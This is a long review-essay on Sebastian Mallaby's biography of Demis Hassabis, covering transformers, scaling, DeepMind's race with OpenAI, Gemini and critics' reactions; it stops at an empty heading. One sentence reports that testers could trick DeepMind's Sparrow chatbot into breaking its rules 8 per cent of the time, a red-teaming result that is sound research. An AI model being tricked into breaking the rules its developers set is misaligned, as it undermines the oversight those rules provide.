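DeepMind lost its lead in AI while its founders were still negotiating with Google. According to tianpan.co, the company held its retreat in Scotland in June 2017. That month, eight researchers elsewhere in Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, and the last chapters of Mallaby's book are about Hassabis trying to catch up.

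### How a transformer predicts text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Mallaby told UX Magazine that these lists work like a map with many dimensions. "Computer" is close to "mouse" in one direction and to "Apple" in another.

What a word means also depends on the words around it, and transformers handle this with a calculation called attention. Take the sentence "The waiter dropped the glass because it was wet." When the network processes "it", it gives each earlier token a score for relevance. Suppose that "glass" scores 2, "waiter" scores 1 and "dropped" scores 0, and ignore the smaller words. A formula turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

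weight = e^score ÷ total of e^score for all the tokens

Here e is about 2.718, so "glass" gets a weight of 0.67, "waiter" 0.24 and "dropped" 0.09. The network then updates its numbers for "it" with information from the three words, mixed in those proportions. Later calculations treat "it" as something much like a glass. A large model does this many times in parallel in each of its dozens of layers.

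At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the lower the probability it gave the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty. If that token was "wet" and the model gave it a probability of 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.30. At 20 per cent, it is 1.61. Training adjusts the network's settings to reduce the average penalty, called the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

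Most earlier language networks read one word at a time, so each step could begin only after the previous one finished. A transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Hassabis told Mallaby that this let the design "grow big enough to take in all of the internet".

Mallaby told Ferriss that Sutskever read the paper on the day it appeared, ran down the corridor to his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford and told him to drop everything and build a language model on it. Sutskever said he reacted so quickly because he had been thinking about how to model sequences since his doctorate.

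### Scaling

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2020 its researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as a model gets more data, more computing power and more adjustable settings, known as parameters. For computing power, their estimate was roughly:

new loss = old loss × (increase in computing power)^−0.05

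Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 per cent. These returns are poor but predictable. A laboratory could train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. The curve predicts only the loss, so nobody could tell from it whether the next model could write a working program.

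GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. In a passage the LessWrong reviewer quotes, Mallaby compares GPT-2 to a four-year-old and GPT-3 to a nine-year-old. The reviewer thinks Mallaby picked the models' most impressive answers and ignored their ability to plan.

### Why DeepMind looked elsewhere

In an extract from the book, Mallaby describes Hassabis explaining his doubts about language in a room above a north London pub. Hassabis picked up a glass and asked whether a system that had read all of Wikipedia would know that the glass would smash if he dropped it. He said it probably would not, and that nobody who had never lifted anything could imagine what a glass weighs. A system may learn how words relate to one another without connecting any of them to the world, which researchers call the grounding problem. DeepMind's business plan had listed the idea that "language is intelligence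 expressed" as an influential mistake.

Hassabis therefore wanted systems that learned by acting. DeepMind built one that played StarCraft II, a war game in which players make decisions continuously and can't see the whole map. Around 2017 its researchers also decided that their simulated worlds, with flat floors and right angles, were too tidy, because human intelligence had evolved among irregular trees and bushes. They built a simulation of nature called Gaia and hoped to show it across a whole wall of their new London offices.

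Mallaby told UX Magazine that Gaia failed because DeepMind did not have enough computing power. An agent might try to pick an apple ten million times and never succeed, so it had no reward to learn from. If picking an apple takes ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. In ten million attempts, it has about one chance in a thousand of succeeding even once. A language model avoids this problem because it gets a correction after every token.

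In another passage that the LessWrong reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that academics tend to look down on engineering, and that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence". Sutskever loved OpenAI partly because it revered engineers. This difference mattered because scaling is largely an engineering problem. It involves cleaning trillions of words of text and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, and it may produce no new scientific idea.

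The notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* add a third reason, that Hassabis spread DeepMind's effort across every promising line of research. OpenAI had the resources for fewer projects and concentrated much more of its effort on one.

Hassabis's doubts about grounding explain why he dismissed the first two GPT models, but he says GPT-3 changed his mind, so those doubts can't explain what happened in the more than two years between its release and ChatGPT's. DeepMind's spread of projects, its attitude to engineering, and Google's caution about releasing a chatbot better explain that period.

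### What Hassabis thinks he got wrong

Hassabis now says that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". One reason he gives is that companies hire people who have experienced the world to test their models. But the original GPT-3 had no training from human testers, so such training can't be what impressed him in 2020. Mallaby explains it better by pointing out that people with bodies wrote the text on the internet, and their descriptions of falling over contain a good deal of information about gravity.

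Hassabis also believes he overestimated how varied human behaviour is. He told Mallaby he would once have put the number of possible behaviours at something like 10⁵⁰. He now says it is closer to 10¹³, or ten trillion, because the internet has about fourteen trillion words and this "seems to be enough" to capture most of what people do.

DeepMind's own work suggests a problem with this argument. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict good human moves from 30 million positions, in a game that has about 10¹⁷⁰, because it found patterns that applied to positions it had never seen. The success of language models may likewise show that human behaviour is regular enough to learn from a limited number of examples, without showing that there is so little of it.

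### The case for DeepMind's choice

DeepMind's focus on games and science was reasonable in 2018 and 2019. Mallaby says GPT-2 could barely count to five, while DeepMind had already beaten the world's best Go players and would soon produce much more useful work on proteins. In *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, published by Faster, Please!, he says Hassabis was then so clearly in the lead that he could choose what to do next. If Hassabis had moved his best people to chatbots in 2018, AlphaFold 2 might have come years later or from somebody else.

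Reinforcement learning also became important for language models. From late 2024, OpenAI and others released "reasoning" models that write out their working before answering. Their developers train them partly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. This is closer to how AlphaGo improved through self-play than to how GPT-3 learned. Mallaby makes this connection, and thinks simulated worlds may return too, because training robots in them is cheaper than repairing broken robot arms.

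But language models supplied the knowledge that made reinforcement learning work so well. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never proves a theorem, just as Gaia's agents almost never picked an apple. A model trained on millions of pages of mathematics will sometimes produce a correct proof, which reinforcement learning can then reward. DeepMind was right that text alone would not be enough, but it was wrong to put reinforcement learning before training on text.

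DeepMind could have afforded a serious attempt at language without giving up its work on proteins. According to tianpan.co, it lost £477 million in 2019, or about $649 million. Outside estimates of the cost of GPT-3's main training run are around $5 million.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow

After GPT-3, DeepMind caught up technically faster than the story of a "big miss" suggests. Its researchers trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021.

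DeepMind's researchers then found a mistake in OpenAI's scaling paper, which had recommended using most of any extra computing power to train a bigger model. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded in March 2022 that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla with about as much computing power as they had used for Gopher.

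| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate calculations in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The last column uses a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but beat it by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. Gopher did better in four of those subjects, so tianpan.co overstates the result in saying that Chinchilla won on every benchmark. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. The new finding was how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Millicosm's reviewer sums it up as more size and more data leading to better performance, which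 was already known.

DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it described in September 2022. It had built Sparrow from Chinchilla and trained it to follow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Sparrow could look things up on Google. Testers judged that it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78 per cent of factual questions, and they could trick it into breaking a rule 8 per cent of the time. DeepMind presented Sparrow as research and did not release it to the public.

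By the autumn of 2022, DeepMind understood scaling at least as well as OpenAI did and had a working chatbot, but no one at DeepMind or Google had decided to let people use it.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to the LessWrong reviewer, the book says the company hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby sees the launch as the end of a period in which laboratories were fairly careful about releases. Once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, he writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

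OpenAI built ChatGPT by training a model from its GPT-3.5 series further on human preferences. People ranked alternative answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards answers that the second network scored highly. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, had jointly published an early version of this technique in June 2017, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. The transformer paper, which introduced the Google network design that ChatGPT also used, had appeared the same month.

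Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. TBPN Digest, drawing on its interview with Mallaby, reports that Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back, fearing that invented answers would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of such mistakes than Google had expected.

People were more tolerant of OpenAI than of Google. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement for its chatbot Bard that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Millicosm's reviewer says Google was too slow, taking months to respond to ChatGPT, and then too fast, releasing an unreliable product. Google had more to lose from a bad answer than OpenAI did, so its caution made some sense, even though it meant OpenAI released a chatbot first.

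Hassabis was angry. Mallaby says he visited Hassabis just after ChatGPT's release, and that Hassabis told him "this is war" and said OpenAI had parked its tanks on his front lawn. The LessWrong reviewer dates a very similar remark from the book to five months later. In that version, Hassabis says "wartime" and blames Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The later date fits the mention of Microsoft better, because Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023. But Hassabis may have used the image more than once.

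Google's managers reacted in similar terms, declaring a "code red", according to a December 2022 report in *The New York Times*. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace a search engine, and search advertising paid for nearly everything else at Google, including DeepMind.

### The merger

Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain mostly in California, still competed. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, combined them under Hassabis. In a message to staff, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis recalled that many people had thought general AI a "farfetched science fiction technology" when he started DeepMind.

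Mallaby gives Pichai much of the credit. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a business school would have predicted chaos from merging two rival teams eight time zones apart in the middle of a race. The LessWrong reviewer notes that Pichai comes across as rather short-sighted about AI in the book's account of 2017. Both portraits could be accurate, since the threat to Google's business was much easier to see in 2023.

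On the unSILOed Podcast, Mallaby describes DeepMind as a "skunkworks", a small separate unit that a large company keeps in reserve until a competitor adopts a new technology. That fits how things turned out, though nobody seems to have planned it. Hassabis had spent years trying to take DeepMind out of Google, and if he had succeeded, Pichai could not have turned to it. DeepMind had also spent much of its time on a different technology from the one Google now needed.

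### Strike teams

Mallaby's main explanation for what happened next is the strike team, an idea DeepMind had borrowed from video games. For most of a project, scientists follow their own ideas and work in small groups. Then the leader decides that one approach is good enough to build. According to TBPN Digest, everybody then stops open-ended research and moves to a shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind had done this with AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

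Google Brain had no equivalent. Mallaby calls its research "bottom-up" and "inchoate", and says DeepMind imposed its own method on the Californians.

A strike team suits large language models because a laboratory can afford only a few of the biggest training runs. If ten groups each pursue a different idea, most will get too little computing power to learn anything useful. In a strike team, they can test their ideas on small models and combine the best ones in a single large run. The drawback is that people stop looking for alternatives. Bottom-up research at Google had produced the transformer, so it matters a great deal when the leader chooses to switch away from it.

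It is hard to say how much strike teams contributed to Google's recovery, because so much else changed at the same time. Hassabis's own explanation, in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), is that Google DeepMind combined Google Brain's computing resources with DeepMind's research culture and returned to a more entrepreneurial way of working. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin returned to the office in 2023 and later told employees that sixty hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. In 2024 Google also reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who became a technical leader of its new models.

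Google could pay for all this from its profits, and it designed its own AI chips. Mallaby credited Google as well as Hassabis when he told Axios that "Google plus Demis" had fought back surprisingly well. But Millicosm's reviewer complains that the book tells a story of "Google dumb, Demis smart" and gives too little credit to a company that had invented the transformer and designed its own chips.

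### The first Gemini and its demonstration

Google announced Gemini, the merged laboratory's first major language model, on 6 December 2023. A video released with it seemed to show a person talking to Gemini while drawing a duck and playing simple games on camera. Gemini appeared to follow the camera feed and reply aloud immediately.

In fact, Google's staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene, a hand silently makes the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini recognises the game. Google's own description of the process shows that staff gave it all three hand positions together, asked what the person was doing and hinted that it was a game. In a note under the video, Google admitted that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but it did not mention the typed prompts. A leader of the Gemini project told critics that the prompts and answers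 were real and that the video illustrated what such a product could be like.

The demonstration therefore misrepresented how people could use Gemini more than what it could recognise. But it was impressive because Gemini seemed to respond quickly and follow a scene without help, and viewers could not have known that the model needed hints.

Google's main benchmark claim also compared scores obtained by different methods. Google reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU by generating 32 attempts at each question, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent with a simpler method. With the simpler method, Gemini scored 83.7 per cent, below GPT-4. When both models used 32 attempts, Gemini led by less than three points.

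Millicosm's reviewer accuses Google DeepMind under Hassabis of "overpromising and fiddling with demos", as he had done at Elixir with its souped-up machines, and says Mallaby "refuses to make that connection". The reviewer doesn't name a demo but probably means the Gemini video. The parallel is fair in that both audiences saw something run more smoothly than it would for a customer. The charge is weaker against Hassabis personally, because he ran Elixir and was selling its game himself, whereas Google had its own marketing staff and many reasons to hurry. The comparison still deserved a paragraph, since the biography makes so much of his powers of persuasion and his horror of manipulating people.

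### How good was the comeback?

Gemini improved quickly after that. Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard, in March 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did the same on 18 November, and this is the moment Mallaby has in mind when he says Google overtook OpenAI within two and a half years of the merger. Google published these results with the model:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
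|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 37.5% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.9% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 31.1% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 76.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

On the first three tests, Gemini was well ahead of OpenAI. It was slightly behind both rivals in software, which was becoming the most valuable use of these models.

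Gemini 3 Pro had a small lead on LMArena, a site that shows people two anonymous answers and converts their preferences into chess-style ratings. It was rated 1,501. A day earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had announced a rating of 1,483 for its latest model. By the standard formula, an 18-point lead means people would prefer Gemini's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

OpenAI still took the threat seriously, declaring its own "code red" at the end of 2025, three years after Google's. In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Google was "reaping the rewards" of the merger. Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT but remained less popular with the public. Alphabet said that month that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, up from about 400 million in May 2025. Mallaby put OpenAI's customers at almost a billion, and OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users, a stricter measure than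 monthly users.

Some early readers took Google DeepMind's comeback as settled. AI Book Review writes that the company had "re-emerged as frontier lab front-runner". Mallaby was more careful at the book's launch, saying that Gemini was thought to be the best model in November 2025 but that Claude probably was now. He added that the models were "super close" and that the answer would be different in another three months.

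The evidence available in March 2026 supports that more modest version. In under three years, a period that included a merger, Google had gone from an embarrassing chatbot to one of the two or three best models in the world. Few people had expected this, but Google had not established a lasting lead. The book's timing also helped its story, since a biography that went to press in early 2025 or the summer of 2026 would have needed a different title for its last chapter. By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, according to Fortune (2026).

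DeepMind may also have repeated its earlier mistake with coding tools. The notes to Unsupervised Learning list Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, as the second big product that Hassabis missed by spreading his bets. In *Sebastian Mallaby*, a conversation with the author, Topol asks whether the failure over transformers is happening again with coding, and adds that this is not in the book. Anthropic released Claude Code to its first users in February 2025, nine months before the release of the Gemini model on which the comeback rests.

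## What reviewers praised and criticised, March to August 2026

Most reviewers recommended the book, including several who found serious faults in it. Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that booksellers and librarians use to choose new titles, gave it a starred review. Penguin Random House advertises it as an instant *New York Times* bestseller.

Penguin's page for the British edition quotes praise from three more critics. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* calls the book "the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date", and Gideon Lichfield of *The Economist* calls it "a rich and clearly written account". Tom Whipple of *The Times* enjoyed the tension and joy in Mallaby's account of the scientific challenges. Publishers choose such quotes to sell copies, so they leave out what the critics disliked. Whipple's praise covers only the science, and he may have had reservations about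 the rest.

Opinions of Hassabis's success changed faster than opinions of the book. In an endorsement on the Council on Foreign Relations' page, the investor Michael Moritz says Hassabis led Google to "pole position in the AI race". Millicosm's reviewer, writing in August, puts Google DeepMind "at best a distant third". The reviewer for *IEEE Micro*, whose review was posted on the blog Digitopoly on 30 August, advises people to read the book soon, before its later chapters become dated, and says Mallaby could not have foreseen the explosive growth of coding assistants. That is generous to Mallaby, because Anthropic had released Claude Code thirteen months before the book came out.

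### Access and storytelling

Reviewers agreed most about the value of Mallaby's access. Knowles found "unrivalled insight" into how Hassabis thinks, and the *IEEE Micro* reviewer wrote that insider accounts this rich are rare. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, published in May on the blog of Beauhurst, a British company-data firm, calls the conversations with Hassabis the most illuminating parts of the book.

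One of those conversations shows the value of Mallaby's access. *The Infinity Man*, an April review in the computing newsletter The Chip Letter, quotes a passage in which Mallaby asks Hassabis whether he owns a holiday home, ski chalet, beach house or yacht. Hassabis owns none of them. His one indulgence is some first editions of papers by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which cost him about £5,000. The exchange is funny, and more convincing than simply calling him modest. It does not explain what became of the $136 million he received from Google, apart from some homes for family members.

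Brian Clegg, reviewing the book on a popular science blog in April, thought it became much more engaging after AlphaFold, when OpenAI left DeepMind behind. He argues that people responding to a threat make a better story than people succeeding. He also found the book a little too long, with too much about people outside the central group. Kirkus Reviews praised the same supporting cast as a "vivid tapestry".

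Beauhurst's reviewer sympathises with the detours, because nobody can explain one leading AI company without also discussing its rivals. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) dealt with this by alternating between chapters about Hassabis and chapters about Altman. *The Infinity Man* recommends *Supremacy* as the more compelling account of the race between Google and OpenAI. It describes Cade Metz's *The Genius Makers* as more detailed and somewhat better balanced than Mallaby's book, but harder to read and a few years out of date.

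Millicosm's reviewer suggests that Mallaby exaggerates the obstacles to setting up a company in London, joking that he makes it sound like setting one up in Kathmandu. The *IEEE Micro* reviewer also points to London's wealth, but concludes that if such a large financial centre had so few investors willing to wait for DeepMind, many other British companies may never have started.

### Technical explanation without mathematics

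Mallaby explains deep learning and reinforcement learning at length without equations. The *IEEE Micro* reviewer, writing for computer designers, admired this and called his account of the transformer's invention "marvelous". The LessWrong reviewer, writing in April, had several complaints about other matters but found nothing to criticise in Mallaby's understanding of AI. This is stronger evidence of his understanding than general praise, because the reviewer was looking for mistakes.

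Mallaby relies on comparisons. In one passage that the LessWrong reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that the scientists who built neural networks "often sounded like surprised parents", boasting that a child knew more words than a week earlier. The image conveys the important fact that the researchers had set up the training but had not written the abilities that came out of it and could not fully explain them.

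Comparisons are less effective at conveying quantities. A reader can learn from one that bigger models do better, but not how much extra computing power each small gain requires. Without such numbers, it is hard to see why the race became so expensive. *The Infinity Man* criticises the technical passages for seeming "walled off" from the story. The reviewer wonders whether Mallaby wanted readers to be able to skip them, or wrote them separately so that experts could check them.

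### Religious language and hype

In *The Spectator* in April, Knowles called the book engaging but accused Mallaby of having "wholeheartedly swallowed" the idea that AI will change everything. On the first page, Mallaby describes AI as the most profound transformation since humans became capable of abstract thought some 70,000 years ago, which ranks it above farming, writing and the industrial revolution. Knowles can't tell whether Mallaby believes this or is trying to brighten up a dry subject, since AI research is largely clever people adjusting code for hours. He also thinks the many references to God distract from a remarkable human life that Mallaby tells well.

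Some of the religious language comes from Hassabis, who says in conversations quoted in *The Infinity Man* that doing science is "sort of, like reading the mind of God" and that understanding the universe is "my religion, kind of". A biographer ought to report such remarks, because they help explain why Hassabis works as he does. But Mallaby adds a good deal of his own. He calls one chapter "Out of Eden" and another "The power and the glory", a phrase from the Lord's Prayer. He also writes, without Hassabis's hedges, that Hassabis hopes to build a machine that can take the place in the cosmos that believers once gave to "an all-powerful divinity".

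In November 2026, after Knowles wrote, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mallaby now looks much less gullible for expecting AI to transform science. His comparison with the origin of abstract thought is still unproven, because it concerns all of human life and mathematics is a small part of that. Knowles was right that DeepMind was nowhere near unravelling the mysteries of physics. The Riemann proof came from one of DeepMind's rivals, and although a computer can check every step of a proof, a theory in physics must also agree with experiments.

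Recent progress is a bigger problem for *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a review in the June issue of the British magazine The Critic. The reviewer complains that Mallaby never asks whether Hassabis really believes in AGI, which the review suggests may be a deception. It says that few serious practitioners expect AGI soon and names the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun among the doubters. Both are authorities, but the review makes AGI sound less plausible by defining it as "infinitely wise", which is far more than matching people at almost all cognitive tasks. Its definition also includes solving riddles and making discoveries that people cannot. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so AI has already done something of that sort, with a mathematician guiding it for part of the way.

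The Critic is also careless with facts. The reviewer places the teenage Hassabis at the games studio Lionhead, though he was actually at Bullfrog, and remarks that AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, but it was built to predict their structures.

Clegg doubts AGI for the narrower reason that he thinks large language models are unlikely ever to be the starting point for it. If he is right, some of the book's safety worries are pointless. Claude is a large language model with a lot of further training, and its success in mathematics makes his prediction less secure than it was in April. That success doesn't refute him, because a system can excel at proofs and still fail at much of what people do.

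A critic can make the complaint about religion without thinking AI is weak. The science writer Philip Ball does so in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), an essay of 30 November that is not about Mallaby's book. He accepts in his title that something momentous has happened, but he still condemns the "techno-utopianism and chiliastic rapture cribbed from science fiction" that he sees behind AI's development. Chiliasm is the belief in a coming thousand-year reign of Christ. The phrase would fit parts of Mallaby's portrait rather well, since Hassabis used the science fiction novel *Ender's Game* to explain himself to his biographer.

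### Is Mallaby too kind to Hassabis?

Clegg writes that Mallaby is obviously a "huge" fan of Hassabis, and jokes that Mallaby has found the only child prodigy ever to become a nice, rounded person. Clegg thinks the admiration settles down after a few chapters. On the Indian news site The Wire, the economist Deepanshu Mohan and the researcher Aman Chain say that it "sometimes tips into advocacy". *The Infinity Man* suggests that Mallaby may have grown a little too close to Hassabis during their cosy interviews in the pub, but calls the book "no hagiography".

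Mallaby does cover Hassabis's failures. He blames Hassabis for the collapse of Elixir, devotes a chapter to his unsuccessful struggle with Google, and shows him dismissing the technology that led to ChatGPT. He also records how much Hassabis enjoys the race, though Hassabis says he would have liked to avoid it. Beauhurst's reviewer quotes Mallaby's lines on this: "He was caught up in a terrifying capitalist contest. He relished it."

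Many of these faults are flattering, however, because a man who asks too much of his engineers, cares too much about science or hates to lose can still be the hero. Mallaby also includes some accusations of dishonesty, which are a better test of his willingness to criticise Hassabis. According to The Critic, Suleyman was dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of their employees. Suleyman has reasons to be bitter, but he worked beside Hassabis for years and saw him when investors and journalists were not there.

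The Wire's reviewers read Mallaby's account of Suleyman's departure as even harder on Hassabis. They say Hassabis told Mallaby that power did not interest him for its own sake, yet used a misconduct investigation as cover to quietly push out his co-founder when a conversation might have been enough. That last criticism is too harsh, because staff had complained of bullying, and settling their complaints with a private chat between founders would have failed them. Hassabis could still have had a second motive for wanting Suleyman gone.

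The same reviewers think Mallaby is unfair to Suleyman, whose own account of events is very different, and say the treatment feels like "a case already decided". The LessWrong reviewer, however, had been unenthusiastic about Suleyman's own book but thought much better of him after reading Mallaby's, because Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board. *The Infinity Man* describes the book's Suleyman as well-intentioned, complex and "ultimately tragic".

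Reviewers differed even on Hassabis's temperament. Kirkus Reviews saw a "volatile genius", while *The Infinity Man* saw a strikingly normal person who blends into the background. They would probably have agreed more if Mallaby had simply promoted Hassabis.

The criticism is stronger where it concerns how Mallaby uses his evidence. The LessWrong reviewer points out that Hassabis wants to be both a pure scientist who surpasses Newton and Einstein and a saviour like the hero of *Ender's Game*, who has to lead people at a decisive moment. The reviewer thinks Hassabis is making a mistake by attempting both, because saving the world is a full-time job. Mallaby documents both ambitions but doesn't say whether they interfere with each other. The complaint by Millicosm's reviewer about the Elixir demonstrations also bears on The Critic's question about AGI, because anyone who remembers how Hassabis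 sold that game may fairly ask how Mallaby decided when to believe him.

Beauhurst's reviewer notes that Hassabis's family hardly appears, except when he plays video games with his children, and that Mallaby never tells how Hassabis and his wife fell in love at Cambridge. The reviewer wonders whether this is because Mallaby's access came with conditions. Mallaby has described no such condition, and Hassabis may have declined to talk about his family. This is the easiest of the book's gaps to defend, because his wife and children did not choose to be in a book about AI.

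### The contrast with Sam Altman

The book came out at about the same time as a long *New Yorker* profile of OpenAI's chief executive, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" *The Infinity Man* says the profile offers no single piece of conclusive evidence but steadily accumulates examples of troubling behaviour. By Betteridge's law, an old joke among journalists, the answer to a question in a headline is no. The reviewer thinks Mallaby, by contrast, leaves readers feeling that Hassabis can be trusted.

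The reviewer thinks Mallaby encourages this comparison by repeatedly placing the soft-spoken Hassabis in a pub near his family home, far from Altman and Musk and their "seemingly infinite egos". Hassabis encourages it too, telling Mallaby that Altman "seems like he's doing it for power". The character of the people in charge also seemed like an urgent practical question because Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it considered too powerful for general release.

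The two portraits are poor evidence of which man deserves more trust, because the writers worked so differently. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours but did not interview Altman. As one would expect, The Wire's reviewers find his portrayal of Altman less nuanced than that of Hassabis. A reporter who took only the worst episodes from Mallaby's book could write a damaging profile of Hassabis as well, using the souped-up machines at Elixir, the protein scientist who lost his job as team leader after saying no, and Suleyman's complaint about dissembling.

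*The New Yorker*'s notice of the book, quoted on Penguin's page, praises Mallaby as a "nimble storyteller". It counts Hassabis among the "single-minded personalities plunging the world into an uncertain future" rather than treating him as Sam Altman's opposite.

*The Infinity Man* makes the more important objection that preferring Hassabis to Altman as the builder of AGI does not settle whether anybody should build it. Hassabis partly agrees that his own character is not enough. He told Mallaby that AGI is "humanity-sized" and that humanity should run it, but that he did not know which institutions could do so.

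### How inventions become products, and who pays for them

The *IEEE Micro* reviewer says Mallaby raises two subjects and then drops them. One is what happens to a discovery after scientists make it. Readers learn a great deal about invention at DeepMind, but little about when its work changed Google's services or why some discoveries worked well in products and others did not.

Google's executives refused to let DeepMind become independent partly because they considered AI essential to their business. To judge whether they were right, a reader needs to know how much Google's products had gained from DeepMind by then. Large gains would have given Google a strong commercial reason to refuse, while small ones would suggest it was acting mainly on the hope of future gains.

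The reviewer compares AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol with the earlier success of IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then lost billions of dollars trying to build a business on Watson. The reviewer asks whether to blame IBM's leaders, the way they fitted Watson into other systems, or the markets they chose first. One likely difference is that IBM tried to sell Watson itself, while DeepMind treated AlphaGo as a demonstration and moved its people and ideas to another problem. DeepMind could afford to do this only because Google was paying.

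Mallaby does cover the most expensive failure of this kind, Google's slowness to turn the transformer into a chatbot, and *The Infinity Man* says he does so in "painstaking detail". This only partly answers the criticism, because it explains why a company held back a product rather than how research gets into one when things go well.

The *IEEE Micro* reviewer also complains that the book leaves out public money. Mallaby gives proper credit to Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image-recognition programs. But he does not mention that America's National Science Foundation gave her half a million dollars in 2009, when nobody else would. Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky used ImageNet to train AlexNet, the 2012 program that won many researchers over to neural networks.

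The grant was about a quarter of what Thiel's firm first put into DeepMind. Because the book leaves it out, a reader could easily conclude that modern AI came from a few brilliant people and the rich men who believed in them. The omission also affects the book's moral argument. DeepMind's founders spent years asking what a private company owed the public, and the public's earlier funding of some of the work is part of the answer.

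The reviewer adds that UK Research and Innovation, the British equivalent, gave Hassabis nothing. That body dates only from 2018, so the reviewer must mean the research councils that preceded it. Public money was still important to Hassabis's greatest success, AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures that scientists had collected over decades, largely with public funds. This weakens a reply Mallaby could make, that a biography need not follow grants its subject never received. One famous grant doesn't prove that such funding usually pays off. The reviewer accepts that the foundation also backs many failures, but argues that a few great successes can make up for them.

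### Chips, copyright and labour

Despite its title, the book has little about computing hardware. According to *The Infinity Man*, the main text mentions the chipmaker Nvidia once, and the index has no entry for "GPU", the graphics processing unit on which most laboratories train neural networks. Mallaby mentions Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but doesn't return to it.

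The complaint that Mallaby leaves out the hardware is a good one, even if a newsletter about chips was bound to make it. Neural networks are an old idea, and they began to work so well partly because computers had become fast enough. Without the hardware, the timing looks like the achievement of the people involved. The *IEEE Micro* reviewer, by contrast, thinks the book does show that infrastructure was crucial. Mallaby seems to explain why Hassabis needed Google's computers, but not how such computers came to exist. According to *The Infinity Man*, he therefore also says little about the economic effects of the AI boom, perhaps because they look small beside AGI.

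The Wire's reviewers, Mohan and Chain, are more troubled by the people Mallaby leaves out. He mentions only briefly the rights of the writers, artists and scientists whose work trained the models, and says almost nothing about workers in data centres or the people who review a model's answers. The reviewers argue that these subjects belong to the same moral question as everything else in the book. They have a point even on technical grounds, because ChatGPT depended on people ranking its answers, and a model can learn from the internet only what somebody has already written there.

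They also observe that poorer countries appear mainly as places that will one day benefit from protein databases and medical tools, never as participants in decisions about AI. Mallaby can answer that he was writing about one man and his rivals, who made most of those decisions in London and California. Lack of space is a weaker excuse, since he includes long accounts of OpenAI's internal quarrels.

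### Factual slips

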